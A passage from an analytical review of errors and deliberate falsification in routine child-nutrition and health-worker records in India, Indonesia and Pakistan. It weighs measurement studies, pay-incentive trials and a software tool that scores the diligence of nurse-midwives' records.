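| Ages too young | Lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| Last month's height and weight entered again | Higher | Higher | Little changed |
| Malnourished children missing | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Recording children as shorter than they are lowers the recorded wasting rate, because a shorter child can weigh less without counting as wasted. If a worker measures a thin girl with her knees bent, she appears shorter and less thin than she is.

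The table has no row for manipulation, because a worker who adds 300 g to a child's weight changes the rates exactly as a badly set scale would. This is the main reason a gap cannot prove intent. Errors that lean in one direction can be innocent. For example, a scale that nobody resets to zero adds the same amount to every child's recorded weight, and winter clothes also add weight. Another error, from which nobody stood to gain, is in the printed growth charts that Anganwadi centres have used for 15 years. The newspaper Amar Ujala's *आंकड़ों में गड़बड़ी* (2026) reported that the charts leave out the upper half of the normal weight range. When researchers plotted 209,043 children from the NFHS-5 survey on them, about 12% had a normal weight by the WHO standard but appeared above normal on the chart.

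### India: heights too short and weights too heavy

At least two of these errors would have to occur together to produce the September 2023 figures. Recording children as shorter than they were would raise stunting and lower wasting but not change underweight. Underweight was 14 points lower than in the survey, so either the recorded weights must also have been too high or the centres must have weighed heavier children than the survey did.

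As a rough estimate, if z-scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 and the error is the same for every child, recorded heights would have to be about 0.3 standard deviations too short to raise stunting from 29.3% to 39%. That is a little under 1 cm at the age of two. Recorded weights would have to be about half a standard deviation too heavy, or roughly half a kilogram, to lower the underweight rate from 31.8% to 18%. Together, these two errors would also produce most or all of the gap in wasting.

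#### Height errors look mostly honest

India's government wanted stunting to fall, so workers who falsified heights under pressure would have recorded children as taller than they were, but the heights recorded in 2023 were, on average, too low. The errors also varied from place to place, as one would expect from differences in technique and equipment. Jaacks and colleagues found that recorded heights were greater than in the earlier survey in some states and smaller in others. In Maharashtra, the tracker showed stunting 9 percentage points higher than the survey and wasting 19 points lower, the combination produced by recording heights too low.

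The stunting figures also change too erratically to reflect children's real growth. In the Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Child Malnutrition* (2025), 42% of the measured children in Madhya Pradesh were stunted in June 2025. According to the Free Press Journal's *MP Kids Fall Short On Nutrition* (2026), the rate was 35% in August 2025 and 39% in August 2026, while the underweight rate was 23% in both months. Children's heights cannot change that quickly, and an official who wanted to please superiors would be unlikely to invent a four-point rise in stunting.

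#### Weight errors lean one way everywhere

The weights are harder to explain by chance. Jaacks and colleagues found that recorded weights were higher in the tracker than in the survey in every state and union territory. Worn springs and badly set scales should produce readings that are too high in some states and too low in others, unless the whole country shared a faulty scale design or weighing habit. Weighing children in their clothes could be one such habit, though half a kilogram would be heavy clothing for a toddler in September.

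In June 2025, seven states and territories reported child wasting rates below 2.3%, the rate in the healthy reference population. Ladakh reported 0.25%. If the spread of z-scores there matched the reference, the average child in Ladakh would have to be 0.8 standard deviations heavier for their height than the average healthy child. Random error would have raised these rates, not lowered them. Something in these places shifted the weights upwards, made the recorded children too similar to one another, or kept thin children out of the data.

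#### Missing children cannot account for it

The Ministry of Women and Child Development raised coverage as an explanation for the gap when it gave Parliament the two sets of figures in July 2025. It pointed out that the survey represents all young children, about 137.5 million as projected for 2021, whereas only 73.6 million were on the tracker and centres had measured 70 million of them.

The children outside the tracker could differ greatly from those in it, but the difference would have to be a strange one. If the tracker was right about its 70 million children and the NFHS-6 survey was right about the whole country, then 48% of the remaining children would have to be underweight and 33% wasted, but only 21% stunted. They would be much thinner than the children in the tracker, yet much less often stunted. It is hard to see why such families would stay away from the centres. Jaacks and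 colleagues tested the same explanation directly by keeping only survey children who had been to a centre for a measurement in the past year. Averaged across the states, the tracker still showed 13.7 points less underweight and 12.2 points less wasting than the survey.

#### The fall since 2025

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the tracker's stunting rate fell by eight points. The survey had recorded a six-point fall between rounds about four years apart. Each year, about a fifth of children under five grow out of the age group and newborns replace them. Even if none of the newborns were stunted and no other child's status changed, the rate would fall by only about seven points. The number of children measured also dropped, from 70 million to about 63 million, so a change in which children were measured may have contributed to the fall.

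Better equipment could also have lowered recorded stunting, but more accurate heights wouldn't explain why wasting fell from 5.5% to 3% and underweight from 15.9% to 11%. The government has been paying for new height boards and scales, and if workers stopped measuring children as too short, stunting would fall without any child growing faster. Wasting, which is low weight for height, should then have risen. No survey covers 2025 or 2026, so some of this may be real improvement. If none of it is, recorded weights have become less accurate, and by June 2026 they would be about a kilogram too high for a two-year-old.

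India's height errors are therefore good evidence that workers measure badly. The weight errors are skewed in one direction, which bad measurement could explain only if there were a nationwide fault that nobody has yet identified. Both kinds of error are a problem for developers, because a model trained on these records to predict wasting would learn from labels that are wrong in the same direction almost everywhere, and more data from the same source would not correct this.

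### Indonesia: what happened when researchers remeasured 188 children

A direct test of technique is to have a volunteer and a trained person measure the same child. Ishak, Martianto and Sudikno (2026), in *Validity of e-PPGBM Based Nutritional Status Data in Determining Stunting Prevalence*, did this in North Toraja, a highland district in Sulawesi, in May and June 2025. The year before, the district's stunting rate was 13.6% in e-PPGBM and 27.6% in the national survey.

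The researchers drew 188 children at random from the registers of eight posyandu. Volunteers measured the children with calibrated equipment, and nutrition staff from health centres measured them again as the reference. The staff had nutrition degrees and experience with national surveys, but they came from the same kind of health centre that runs e-PPGBM.

The volunteers found 30.9% of the children stunted and the trained staff found 39.9%. They agreed that 53 children were stunted and 108 were not. The volunteers missed 22 children whom the staff classified as stunted, and wrongly classified five others as stunted. On average, their height-for-age z-scores were 0.12 too high, with a standard deviation of 0.72. The overestimate was largest in babies under one, at 0.56, though there were only 24 of them. *Comparison of anthropometric data quality in children aged 6-23 and 24-59 months* likewise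 found that surveys in humanitarian settings measured children under two less well than older ones, because the younger children are restless and have to be measured lying down.

Volunteers with good equipment still missed 29% of the stunted children, which supports the error view in one respect. Errors like these would also distort a test of an AI model. If a developer used the volunteers' results to score a model that agreed with the trained staff on every child, the model would be marked wrong on 27 of the 188 children. Of the 75 children it flagged as stunted, 22 would count as false alarms.

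Other results fit the error view less well. Random errors of this size, combined with an average bias of 0.12, should have lowered the stunting rate by only about two points, from 40% to 38%. It fell by nine points because the mistakes were concentrated among children who really were stunted. If mistakes in both directions had been equally likely, a split as uneven as 22 to 5 would occur less than once in 500 tries. The volunteers may have read the scale to match the height they expected, remembered the child's last result, or been reluctant to call a child stunted. Ishak and colleagues treat the errors as a matter of skill, and their data can't separate these possibilities.

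If volunteers elsewhere in the district found the same proportion of the true rate as these volunteers did, the survey's 27.6% would have appeared as about 21% in e-PPGBM, the district's routine records. The recorded rate was 13.6%. On this rough estimate, measuring technique explains a little less than half of the gap. The children came from the register, so families who had never registered cannot explain the rest. It could come from worse equipment on ordinary measuring days, children nobody measured that month, copying and typing mistakes, or deliberate changes. Volunteers in a study also know that someone will check their results.

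Nationally, recorded heights would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations too tall, or 2 cm for a two-year-old, to lower the recorded stunting rate from 21.6% to 7.7%. That is about six times the average bias in North Toraja. Missing children could help explain the gap only if coverage were low. If e-PPGBM covered half of Indonesia's young children, 35% of the rest would have to be stunted, which is just conceivable. If it covered 85%, virtually all of the rest would have to be stunted.

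Records from Magelang, a district in Central Java, had good coverage but still showed a lower stunting rate than the 2022 survey. In *Evaluation of Anthropometric Data Quality for Children from Electronic-Based Nutrition Surveillance*, Riyanto, Purwaningrum and Lazuardi (2025) agreed on nine quality checks with a panel of experts and applied them to these records. The records also scored well on completeness and received 85.8 overall, but they scored poorly on the last digits of the weights and heights.

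Equipment and training were poor in both countries, yet in 2023 India's records understated children's heights and Indonesia's overstated them. Poor technique alone doesn't predict which way the error will go. The pressure that Ethiopian and Indian health workers described would explain why Indonesia's recorded heights were too high, but not why India's records showed too much stunting.

### How workload turns into wrong entries

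Overworked staff can introduce a different kind of error between the measurement and the database. Pregnancy registers show this well because births and visits leave traces outside the register. *Management of possible serious bacterial infection in young infants closer to home* describes a project in Himachal Pradesh, northern India, that needed village registers of pregnancies and births. These were incomplete, mainly because almost half of the local health posts had no nurse-midwife and the remaining nurse-midwives had to cover the vacant posts too. Community health workers' separate registers of home visits to newborns also had gaps. About 80% of the workers said that they didn't know how to fill in some sections or that it took too long. Another 10% had no register, and the remaining 10% couldn't reach homes because of bad weather or poor access.

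According to *Utility of local health registers in measuring perinatal mortality*, midwives in Pekalongan, Indonesia, wrote details of births in handbooks because the official registers were bulky, then copied them into the registers just before the monthly report was due. Some information was lost because of shorthand, misspellings and illegible handwriting, which can happen even when nobody wants a particular result.

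Lost and blank entries can still bias a rate. A missing birth makes the count too low, and if staff are more likely to lose track of babies who die, the recorded death rate falls too. Copying old weights makes growing children look too light, the opposite of the error in India. Workload can explain many kinds of wrong entry, but it does not readily explain why recorded weights would be too high across a whole country.

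Whether a worker leaves a missing measurement blank or guesses depends on how a blank affects her. Some of the workers in Himachal Pradesh could not make their visits and left the register empty, which is honest and easy for a developer to detect. In a programme that pays for 80% coverage, a worker who is equally short of time has a reason to guess. *Evaluation of the Performance of Anganwadi Workers* found that only 400 of 734 enrolled children were present at the South Indian centres it covered. Attendance at a monthly weighing can differ from attendance on an ordinary day, and workers can weigh children at home. But workers would have to do a good deal of extra work to get from 54% present to the 94% measured that the tracker reports nationally.

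Experts interviewed for *Assessing maternal nutrition policy and programmatic landscape in India* described workload and pressure together. They said that workers have to document every service for several programmes at once, and may feel they have to show complete performance and become afraid to report true numbers when inflated ones look better. They also said that the reported number of pregnant women was wrong in many villages. A heavier workload makes it harder to do the work and leaves workers with more to hide, so it can't be treated as a purely innocent explanation separate from pressure.

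The Ethiopian review by Zerfu and colleagues contains similar evidence, even though it emphasises capacity. If staff were merely overstretched, they should over-report and under-report about equally. In one of the studies the review summarises, 32% of reports were too high and 11% too low. In another, staff over-reported antenatal visits, postnatal care and full vaccination, and under-reported malaria, tuberculosis and severe malnutrition. Officials put national coverage with three doses of a basic childhood vaccine at 96% in 2016, while a household survey found 53%. Researchers attributed that gap to poor training, uncertain population figures and false reporting to gain recognition and promotion. A district that underestimates its number of infants can honestly report coverage that is far too high, but that error cannot explain why a clinic reports more vaccinations than its own register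 contains.

### Traces in the individual records

National rates can rule out some explanations, and the child-level data can distinguish between many of the rest. The last digits of measurements, repeated values, and the number of children on either side of a cut-off are all useful for this.

#### Last digits

If workers read a scale to the nearest 100 g, each final digit from 0 to 9 should appear in about 10% of the weights. People tend to round to 0 or 5, which is called digit preference. A common index adds up how far each digit's share is from 10% and halves the total, which gives the percentage of measurements that would need a different last digit to make the distribution even. The index ranges from 0, when all digits are equally common, to 90, when every measurement ends in the same digit. Good data should score 20 or less.

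dos Santos and Conde (2024), in *Qualidade de dados antropométricos de crianças menores de 5 anos*, calculated this for 23 million children in Brazil's routine records from 2008 to 2020. The index was 38 for weight and 88 for height. An index of 88 is what one would get if about 98% of heights ended in zero, so nearly everyone had rounded to the whole centimetre. In Magelang, Riyanto and colleagues reported digit preference of 24% for weight and 63% for height, with clusters at 0 and 5.

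Rounding to the nearest centimetre hardly affects the stunting rate, because the error is at most half a centimetre and goes both ways. Digit preference is more useful as a sign that people worked quickly or guessed. It is weak evidence of dishonesty, because a worker who reads a scale roughly and one who invents a weight at her desk may both write 10.0 kg.

The spread of the z-scores is more informative. Careless measuring should make it too wide. Brazil's height-for-age scores had a standard deviation of 1.74, above the 1.1 to 1.4 that dos Santos and Conde considered acceptable, and over 4% of the scores were biologically implausible. Invented measurements may well make the spread too narrow, because a person who makes up a child's weight will usually choose an ordinary one. If carelessness were the main problem in India, the spread there should also be too wide, with too many extremely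 thin children and too many extremely heavy ones. The very low wasting rates suggest otherwise. But outsiders can't calculate the spread, because the public tracker data contain only monthly national and state totals.

#### Repeated values

The same weight two months in a row is often genuine. The underweight cut-off for boys rises by about 150 g a month just after their second birthday, so if a boy's weight follows that line and the worker rounds to the nearest half kilogram, his recorded weight can stay the same for three months. A run of six months is harder to explain, and so is a whole centre where no child's height has changed. Such repeats show that nobody measured the children, but the worker may have copied the old figures because the scale was broken.

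#### Bunching just above a cut-off

A shortage of children just below a cut-off and a surplus just above it is the strongest sign of intent, as the birth weights in German hospitals showed. But digit preference can produce the same pattern. The underweight cut-off for boys of 26 months is 10.0 kg, and a hurried worker would also round to that number, so a cluster of boys recorded at exactly 10.0 kg is very weak evidence of intent.

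However, the underweight cut-off varies with age and sex, so an analyst can compare boys of 26 months with boys of 24 months, whose cut-off is 9.7 kg. If workers are only rounding, recorded weights in both groups will cluster at 10.0 kg. If they are raising weights to move children out of the underweight category, the younger boys' weights will cluster at 9.7 or 9.8 kg. Broken scales, heavy clothes and missing children would not make the cluster shift with the age-specific cut-off.

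Even this test detects only one way of cheating. A worker who writes 11 kg for every thin child produces no bunching at the cut-off, and one who never registers thin children leaves no record to examine. Clear bunching would be strong evidence of manipulation in India or Indonesia, but its absence would not rule manipulation out. To find the cases this test misses, someone has to weigh the children again.

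## The view that better-designed pay and monitoring make reports more honest

Some economists think that incentives lead to false records only when managers design them badly. Workers with no incentive can neglect their work. Pakistan's Lady Health Workers are government employees who should each visit every household in their area once a month. For *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, Khan (2023) surveyed ten random households per worker every month in Haripur district. Workers on the ordinary flat salary, whose visits no manager monitored, reached only 35% of the households. A bonus of up to 2.9% of salary, based on the number of households served, raised this by 9.7 percentage points. The figures came from the households, so workers could not have produced the gain by recording visits that never happened.

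The bonus did not increase work on tasks it didn't cover, such as antenatal checks. Another group of workers received no bonus but watched a video of the district's health officer explaining the purpose of their work, and discussed it in three monthly sessions. They made fewer extra visits than the bonus group (5.7 points), but they also did more of the other tasks.

That trial measured the work people did, but not whether their reports were honest. A worker can make more real visits and still invent others, so testing honesty requires comparing her reports with what happened in the homes she says she visited.

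### Auditing a week of household visits

*Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data* (Khan and Mustafi, 2026) makes this comparison in the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Lady Health Workers recorded each visit and its date on paper for a six-day working week. Independent auditors then went to a random sample of the homes to check whether the worker had come.

The auditors could not confirm about 36% of the visits. The unconfirmed share was about 10% for visits dated Monday, 27% for Wednesday, 56% for Friday and 65% for Saturday. Khan and Mustafi call these reports false, although an auditor can also fail to confirm a real visit, for instance if the person who answers the door was out on the day of the visit. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the rise over the week, because if people were forgetting visits, Monday's would be the hardest to confirm.

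The 36% may not apply to Lady Health Workers in general. It comes from the control group of a pay experiment on 175 workers whom the researchers had identified as prone to putting work off. If the control group contained only such workers, the rate for the whole workforce could be lower.

A worker who invents a visit may also have to invent the details she records on each one about pregnancies, vaccinations and children's health. The government uses these reports to plan vaccine drives and medicine stocks. Suppose a developer trained a model to find neglected households, with "visited this week" as the label. At this error rate, more than a third of the visits in the training data would be ones that nobody at the home could confirm. The developer could discard the entries for Friday and Saturday, but if workers go to the nearest homes first, the remaining data would under-represent remote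 families.

### Deadlines as a cause of false reports

Khan and Mustafi suspect that workers procrastinate because of present bias, the tendency to give effort today more weight than the same effort later. Suppose a visit would take a worker 10 units of effort on Monday, 11 on Tuesday and 12 on Wednesday, because delay makes the week harder to organise. She gives all future effort only 80% of its true weight. On Monday, going that day feels like 10 units and going on Tuesday feels like 8.8 (80% of 11), so she waits. She sincerely plans to go on Tuesday, because going on Wednesday feels like 9.6. But on Tuesday, going that day feels like 11 units and going on Wednesday still feels like 9.6, so she waits again.

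By Friday she might have 24 visits left and time for 20. If nobody is likely to check, she can record the other four as done with little risk. The theory applies only if workers expect little punishment for lying, according to *Personal Statement*, Khan's research summary. A quota and a deadline are then enough to lead her to misreport, even if nobody demands a better number and she meant to do all the work.

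The researchers estimated each worker's present bias beforehand from how she chose to spread a real task over time. False reports rose most steeply over the week among the most present-biased workers, as the theory predicts. Khan also describes an earlier trial with polio vaccinators in Pakistan, which provides evidence that procrastination affects this kind of work. The trial used similar estimates to tailor each person's pay contract, which brought performance 30% closer to the policy goal.

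However, one feature of the data fits the theory badly. Workers reported around 6.5 visits a day from Tuesday onwards, but only about 4.7 were real on Wednesday, 2.9 on Friday and 2.3 on Saturday. If workers had put off their visits, they should have made more real ones as the deadline approached, but they seem to have made fewer. The same pattern would appear if workers listed their real visits first, whenever they had made them, and filled the remaining days with invented ones, or if they worked shorter days on Fridays and Saturdays. The audits are good evidence that false reports cluster before the deadline, but weaker evidence that procrastination is the cause.

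The best remedy depends on the cause. If a backlog is to blame, a daily quota of six visits might work better than a weekly quota of 36, because a worker could never fall more than a day behind. If workers are filling up a form, a daily quota might only spread the false entries over the week. Khan and Mustafi did not test this.

### Three ways to pay 500 rupees

The researchers changed the pay instead. Each present-biased worker had an equal chance of getting any of three pay schemes, and learned which one by phone two days before the week began. *Financial Incentives and Dishonesty*, the trial's public registration (Khan, 2026), lists the exact amounts in Pakistani rupees.

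| Scheme | Fixed payment | Per visit, first three days | Per visit, last three days | Total for 18 visits in each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (control) | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Uniform | 200 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 499 |
| Front-loaded | 200 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 501 |

Payment stopped at 36 visits. The three schemes cost about the same if a worker reports 36 visits spread evenly over the week, so a difference in honesty would come from how the money was paid, not the amount. The front-loaded scheme is meant to give procrastinators a reason to go out on Monday.

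Khan and Mustafi found less false reporting under the two schemes that paid for reported visits than under flat pay. One would expect more, because both schemes paid as much for a false report as for a true one, while an extra reported visit earned nothing under flat pay. In the later part of the week, 56% of reports were false under flat pay, compared with 42% (in the summary) or 45% (in the main text) under uniform pay.

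According to the text, front-loaded pay reduced the rate "less sharply", but to 41%, which would be the larger fall. The most likely explanation is that the two figures are swapped in the main text. Uniform pay would then have reduced the rate to 41% or 42%, and front-loaded pay to 45%. This would also fit the description of the effect of uniform pay as a drop of "roughly a quarter".

The small sample matters more than the exact figure. The registration allows for up to six audited visits per worker. With about 58 workers in each group and three late-week audits per worker, the late-week rate would depend on roughly 175 visits per group. The difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and more if each worker's visits tend to be all true or all false. A fall of 14 points could be real, but the sample would be too small to distinguish 41% from 45%.

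The researchers estimated each worker's true visits for the week by multiplying the visits reported by the share that auditors confirmed. A worker on flat pay made about 26. Uniform pay added about four visits, while front-loaded pay, which was designed for procrastinators, added only about two. The paper reports the increase from front-loaded pay as 8% in its summary and 9.8% in its text. Two extra visits on top of 26 would be about 8%, so the higher figure may refer to all reported visits.

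Even under the better scheme, about four in ten late-week reports were false. Uniform pay removed only one or two invented visits per worker each week, so a developer would still need audits to know which records to trust.

These seem to be early results from a trial that is still running. The intervention began in October 2025 and is due to end on 31 December 2026, with up to 450 workers. Khan registered the trial on 7 July 2026, with the same three groups and the same total payment. Researchers normally register a trial to commit to their outcomes before they see the data, but the June policy brief had already reported these results. Khan's website lists a paper with Mustafi on the subject as work in progress. If the pattern holds in the larger sample, the case for uniform pay will be much stronger.

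### Paying Anganwadi workers for children's weight

A worker has much less control over a child's weight than over whether she makes a visit, and the weight is also easy to alter on paper. Singh and Masters (2017), in *Impact of caregiver incentives on child health*, tested whether paying workers for improvements in children's weight would help at 160 Anganwadi centres in the north Indian city of Chandigarh. They offered workers 200 Indian rupees for each child who moved up a category over three months, from severely to moderately underweight or from moderately underweight to normal, minus 200 for each child who moved down. The total could not fall below zero. A second group received a fixed 200 rupees, and a third received only their salary of about 4,000 rupees a month.

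Between October 2014 and January 2015, children at centres where workers could earn performance pay gained about 220 g more than children at centres without it, who gained about 550 g. The share of children who were underweight fell by 5.6 percentage points relative to the centres without performance pay. A second round of performance pay brought a similar improvement. After the payments ended, there was no further significant gain, but the earlier gain did not disappear.

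A hired team independent of the programme's managers, rather than the workers, weighed and measured the children, and hired supervisors checked the weights of a random sample. Singh and Masters chose this arrangement partly to prevent workers from gaming the scheme. The fall in underweight therefore did not come from false entries by the workers, but the trial also did not test whether performance pay makes workers' own records more honest.

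The same scheme could lead to badly distorted records under the usual arrangement, where the worker weighs the children and keeps the register. Each worker received a card listing every child's current weight and the weight the child needed to reach in three months. Because an outsider did the weighing, the worker could use the card to see which children needed the most help. If she had recorded the weights herself, she could also have copied the target weights from the card into the register.

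#### How strong the Chandigarh result is

A lottery decided which of 76 centres in one part of the city received performance pay and which received the fixed bonus. The 84 unpaid centres were in a different part, where more children were underweight to begin with. The 5.6-point fall comes from comparing the performance-pay centres with these unpaid centres, so the comparison was not randomised, though Singh and Masters checked that the two groups had followed similar trends in the three months before the payments. The range of statistical uncertainty is also wide, from almost no effect to a fall of about 11 points.

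The randomised comparison was less conclusive. The fixed bonus reduced underweight by 3.3 points, and the difference between its effect and that of performance pay could easily be due to chance. Some of the benefit may have come from the cards, the attention and receiving any bonus at all. The reported height gain is another reason for caution. Children grew about 1 cm more over three months than those in the unpaid centres, a large difference given that a healthy four-year-old grows about 1.7 cm in that time. Differences in how the teams measured could have produced part of the gain.

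Hired staff make mistakes too. *Performance bonuses in the public sector* (Singh and Masters, 2020) compared two kinds of contest among 85 other Chandigarh workers. Private survey staff weighed the children, and many of the weights still fell on whole kilograms. In one contest, the best worker in each neighbourhood won the whole prize. In the other, workers divided the same amount per head in proportion to their results. After three months, the share of children who were underweight was 4.3 percentage points lower with the divided prize, mainly because lower-ranked workers did better.

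#### The West Bengal trial

*Performance Pay and Malnutrition* (Singh and Mitra, 2016) reports a fully randomised version, run in 2012 with 209 centres in Maheshtala, a city near Kolkata. A lottery assigned whole clusters of centres to one of four groups. Workers in the first group could earn 100 rupees for each net improvement, and those in the second could earn 200. Workers in the third could earn a share of a common pot that depended on how they did compared with others. The fourth group had no bonus.

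Only the 200-rupee payment had a significant effect. It cut severe underweight by 6.3 percentage points in three months, a striking drop given that only about 9% of the children were severely underweight at the start. Under a stricter calculation of the uncertainty, this result was significant only at the 10% level. Overall underweight fell by 4.6 points, which was not quite significant. About a quarter of the children missed the second weighing, though the share was similar in all groups.

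Here too, Singh and Mitra hired trained outsiders to weigh the children on digital scales, because earlier studies had found people gaming incentives. The researchers used the workers' registers only to check that the groups had followed similar trends before the trial. They did not test whether the payments changed what workers wrote in the registers afterwards.

#### Real improvement near the cut-off

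Performance pay can make accurate weights look manipulated. In the first Chandigarh trial, moderately underweight children who were close to the target gained about 0.14 standard deviations more than children at the unpaid centres, while those further away gained about 0.07 more. The estimates are too imprecise to show that workers favoured children close to the target, but the scheme gave them a reason to. If they did, fewer children would be left just below the cut-off, which an analyst could mistake for a sign of altered weights. Real growth should leave a more blurred pattern than altered weights would, because workers can't control a child's weight gain to the nearest 100 g.

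### Why pay per visit and scorecards had opposite effects

The village secretaries in Telangana inflated their reports slightly more when they received scorecards, whereas the Pakistani health workers invented fewer visits when their pay depended on how many visits they reported. Both groups reported on their own work, but the two experiments differed in almost every other respect.

| | Pakistan, uniform pay | Telangana, scorecards |
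|---|---|---|
| Task reported | Visits to named households | Roads, drains, planting, meetings and other village work |
| Stakes | Up to about 300 rupees | No money, but a score and a rank |
| Comparison group | Flat payment of about the same size | Same reports, no scorecard |
| Time span | One working week | About three and a half months |
| Sample | 175 present-biased workers, in three groups | Secretaries across most of a state |
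| Check on the reports | Auditors visited households | Supervisors inspected villages |
| Knowledge of the check | Not stated | Knew of inspections, but the planned warning about comparing reports ran into disruption |

The task may be the most important difference. A health worker who wants a better result can usually visit another house, but a Telangana secretary may be unable to make the village any cleaner. Arun and colleagues report that elected village heads controlled budgets and could keep resources such as the tractor needed for planting, and that some villages were too large to clean with the money provided. If secretaries can't improve the village, they can raise the score only by changing the entry. This would also explain why the secretaries who were most likely to improve tended to inflate their reports least, and why Ethiopian managers who demanded more births got false reports.

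But in Burkina Faso, clinics earned a fee for household visits that staff could have made, and staff seem to have falsified them anyway. The sums were larger and the scheme ran longer than in Pakistan, which may explain the difference. A worker may not learn in one week how safely she can cheat, and staff in Burkina Faso had learned what auditors looked for. The Pakistani result could therefore fade or reverse if the payments continued for a year.

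Honesty also had more room to improve in Pakistan, where more than half of the late-week visits were already false, than in Telangana, where the supervisors' inspections had shown little inflation to begin with. And people who procrastinate may respond differently to a small payment than others would.

The stakes are harder to compare than they seem. The secretaries wanted permanent jobs, but by law the department could use only its own data, such as supervisors' inspections, to decide who got one. An inflated report would not have directly secured a job, but it could still have improved a secretary's rank, and some secretaries may not have known the rule.

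Who receives the information may matter as well. Khan summarises a study of a phone-based system for monitoring nearly 3,000 clinics in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Inspections increased, but doctors' attendance improved only when the system flagged the worst clinics to senior managers. The Telangana scorecards, by contrast, went to the secretaries themselves. The Punjab study suggests that monitoring can improve real work if someone with authority acts on it. It doesn't show that staff would keep reporting their own numbers honestly, and the Indian district rankings, where senior officials did act on bad figures, give good reason to doubt that they would.

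It is still unclear why a health worker would invent fewer visits when each one earned her 8.3 rupees. The cap makes this a little less puzzling, since most workers were already reporting close to 36 visits and had little to gain from inventing more. Khan and Mustafi suggest that uniform pay makes honest reporting more attractive near the deadline, but a false report earned the same payment. Perhaps claiming money for a visit that never happened feels more like theft than just recording it on a form. Workers may also have assumed that someone who pays per visit will check, for example by phoning the household. If false claims feel like theft, a government could leave the reports unchecked, but if workers were expecting checks, the effect would wear off once they noticed that nobody was checking. The groups in the registered trial differ only in how they are paid, so its full results will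 not show which explanation is right unless the researchers also vary what workers know about the audits.

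## The view that software can detect or replace false entries

With training or better-designed pay, the worker still writes her own records. Some developers want software to check her entries, or to produce the measurement itself so that she has nothing to type. Neither approach requires knowing how much of the error is deliberate. A checker only has to flag entries that are probably wrong, and a camera that estimates weight would rule out both misread dials and invented numbers.

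### Scoring nurse-midwives in Rajasthan

In *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare*, Karunasena, Ambiya and colleagues (2021) describe a tool for checking health records in Rajasthan, in north-western India. Government nurse-midwives there examine pregnant women and infants at village health camps, and each is responsible for about 200 people. The researchers built the tool with Khushi Baby, a non-profit whose software tracked over 40,000 mothers and infants. Khushi Baby wanted to use the nurse-midwives' records to predict stillbirths and low birth weight, but didn't trust the data.

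There were good reasons to suspect false entries. The state's database listed fewer than half the expected deaths of mothers and children. Blood pressure readings looked rounded, and high readings were rarer than expected among pregnant women. In an earlier version of the paper, Karunasena and colleagues also report that nearly all the recorded urine tests were normal, although many camps had no private toilet and staff often didn't ask women for a sample.

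Standard anomaly detection looks for records that differ from the majority, so it fails when most records are poor. When the researchers tried it, it flagged about 11% of the workers, whose records looked hardly any worse than everyone else's. The researchers call the problem "non-diligence" rather than fraud because they think poor data often has causes beyond the worker's control.

#### From records to a score

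The system starts with 11 rules from public health experts. Five describe suspicious patterns:

- too many blood pressures of exactly 120/80 or 110/70
- too few women with high blood pressure
- too many urine tests that found nothing
- an implausibly high or low share of women with anaemia
- too few women with severe anaemia

The other six check for contradictions. For example, if a worker enters "no equipment available" for some women but records readings from the same equipment for others at the same camp, at least one of the entries is probably wrong, because she is supposed to choose a different option if the equipment breaks halfway through.

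Khushi Baby had already been using these rules with fixed limits, for example flagging a camp if 70% of its blood pressure readings were identical. Every worker broke at least one rule and nobody broke all 11, so the limits flagged either everyone or no one.

Karunasena and colleagues replaced the limits with a comparison between workers. For each rule, they calculate a worker's percentage for the month and compare it with the percentages of all workers in all earlier months. If her share of 120/80 and 110/70 readings is higher than 90% of those earlier figures, she gets 0.9 for that rule. They call this number a probability of non-diligence, but it is a rank, not the chance that she was careless. Ranking partly allows for conditions that make a test hard for everyone, but it also hides faults that everyone shares. Even in the group of workers with the best records, 97% of urine tests found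 nothing, so the ranks for that rule mostly separate workers who recorded nearly the same results.

The software combines the 11 numbers into a diligence score by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. A higher score means poorer records. A worker with no suspicious patterns would get 0, someone exactly in the middle on every rule would get 1.66, and the worst possible score is about 3.3.

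The software also uses clustering to sort each worker's months into three groups, putting months with similar percentages together, so that field staff can see what kind of problem she has. The table gives each group's average on five of the rules.

| Share of records | Few problems | Repeated values | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure of 120/80 or 110/70 | 10.5% | 70.4% | 11.3% |
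| Severe anaemia | 12.7% | 3.8% | 10.4% |
| "No equipment" for blood sugar, but others tested | 1.5% | 8.1% | 60.0% |
| "No equipment" for fetal heart rate, but others tested | 7.3% | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| "No equipment" for urine, but others tested | 2.3% | 4.9% | 27.4% |

A worker who records repeated values may not be using her blood pressure cuff. One whose entries contradict each other may be running out of test strips, or skipping tests when the queue is long. A monitor can use the groups to decide where to look, but would have to visit to find the actual cause.

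Finally, the system predicts next month's score from the previous six, so that someone can step in early. The predictions explained about 26% of the variation in scores between workers in December 2020 and January 2021.

The system had only about a year of data from 74 workers. Some had recorded few patients, and a comparison with the state's database showed that they were leaving much of their data out of the digital system, so the researchers removed eight workers. The score therefore does not cover the workers with the most incomplete records, and a worker could avoid being scored by entering very little.

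#### The field check

In February and March 2021, Khushi Baby's monitors each spent a week with a randomly chosen nurse-midwife and answered a list of questions about her work, such as whether she took every woman's blood pressure or filled in values without checking. They made 37 observations, and the researchers dropped one because its answers contradicted each other. The software had meanwhile classified the 20 workers with the best predicted scores as diligent and the 36 with the worst as non-diligent. It classified the ten in between using their past trends and groups.

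The software and the monitors agreed on 24 of the 36 workers (67%), judging 11 diligent and 13 non-diligent. Of the other 12, the software flagged six whom the monitors considered diligent and passed six whom they considered non-diligent. Two judges who each rejected about half the workers at random would agree half the time, so 67% is a modest improvement on chance. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be from 50% to 80%.

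Karunasena and colleagues claim a success rate of 84%. They count as successes the six workers whom only the software had flagged, because those workers' records from the weeks of observation also broke some of the rules. But the score consists of those same rules, so this shows only that the workers broke them again. All six cases involved the rules on anaemia or normal urine tests, which an honest worker can break by chance in a single week. If 12.7% of women are severely anaemic, as in the group with the fewest problems, a camp of ten women will have no severe case about a quarter of the time. The 67% figure is the only one that comes from an outside check, though the monitors could have missed things.

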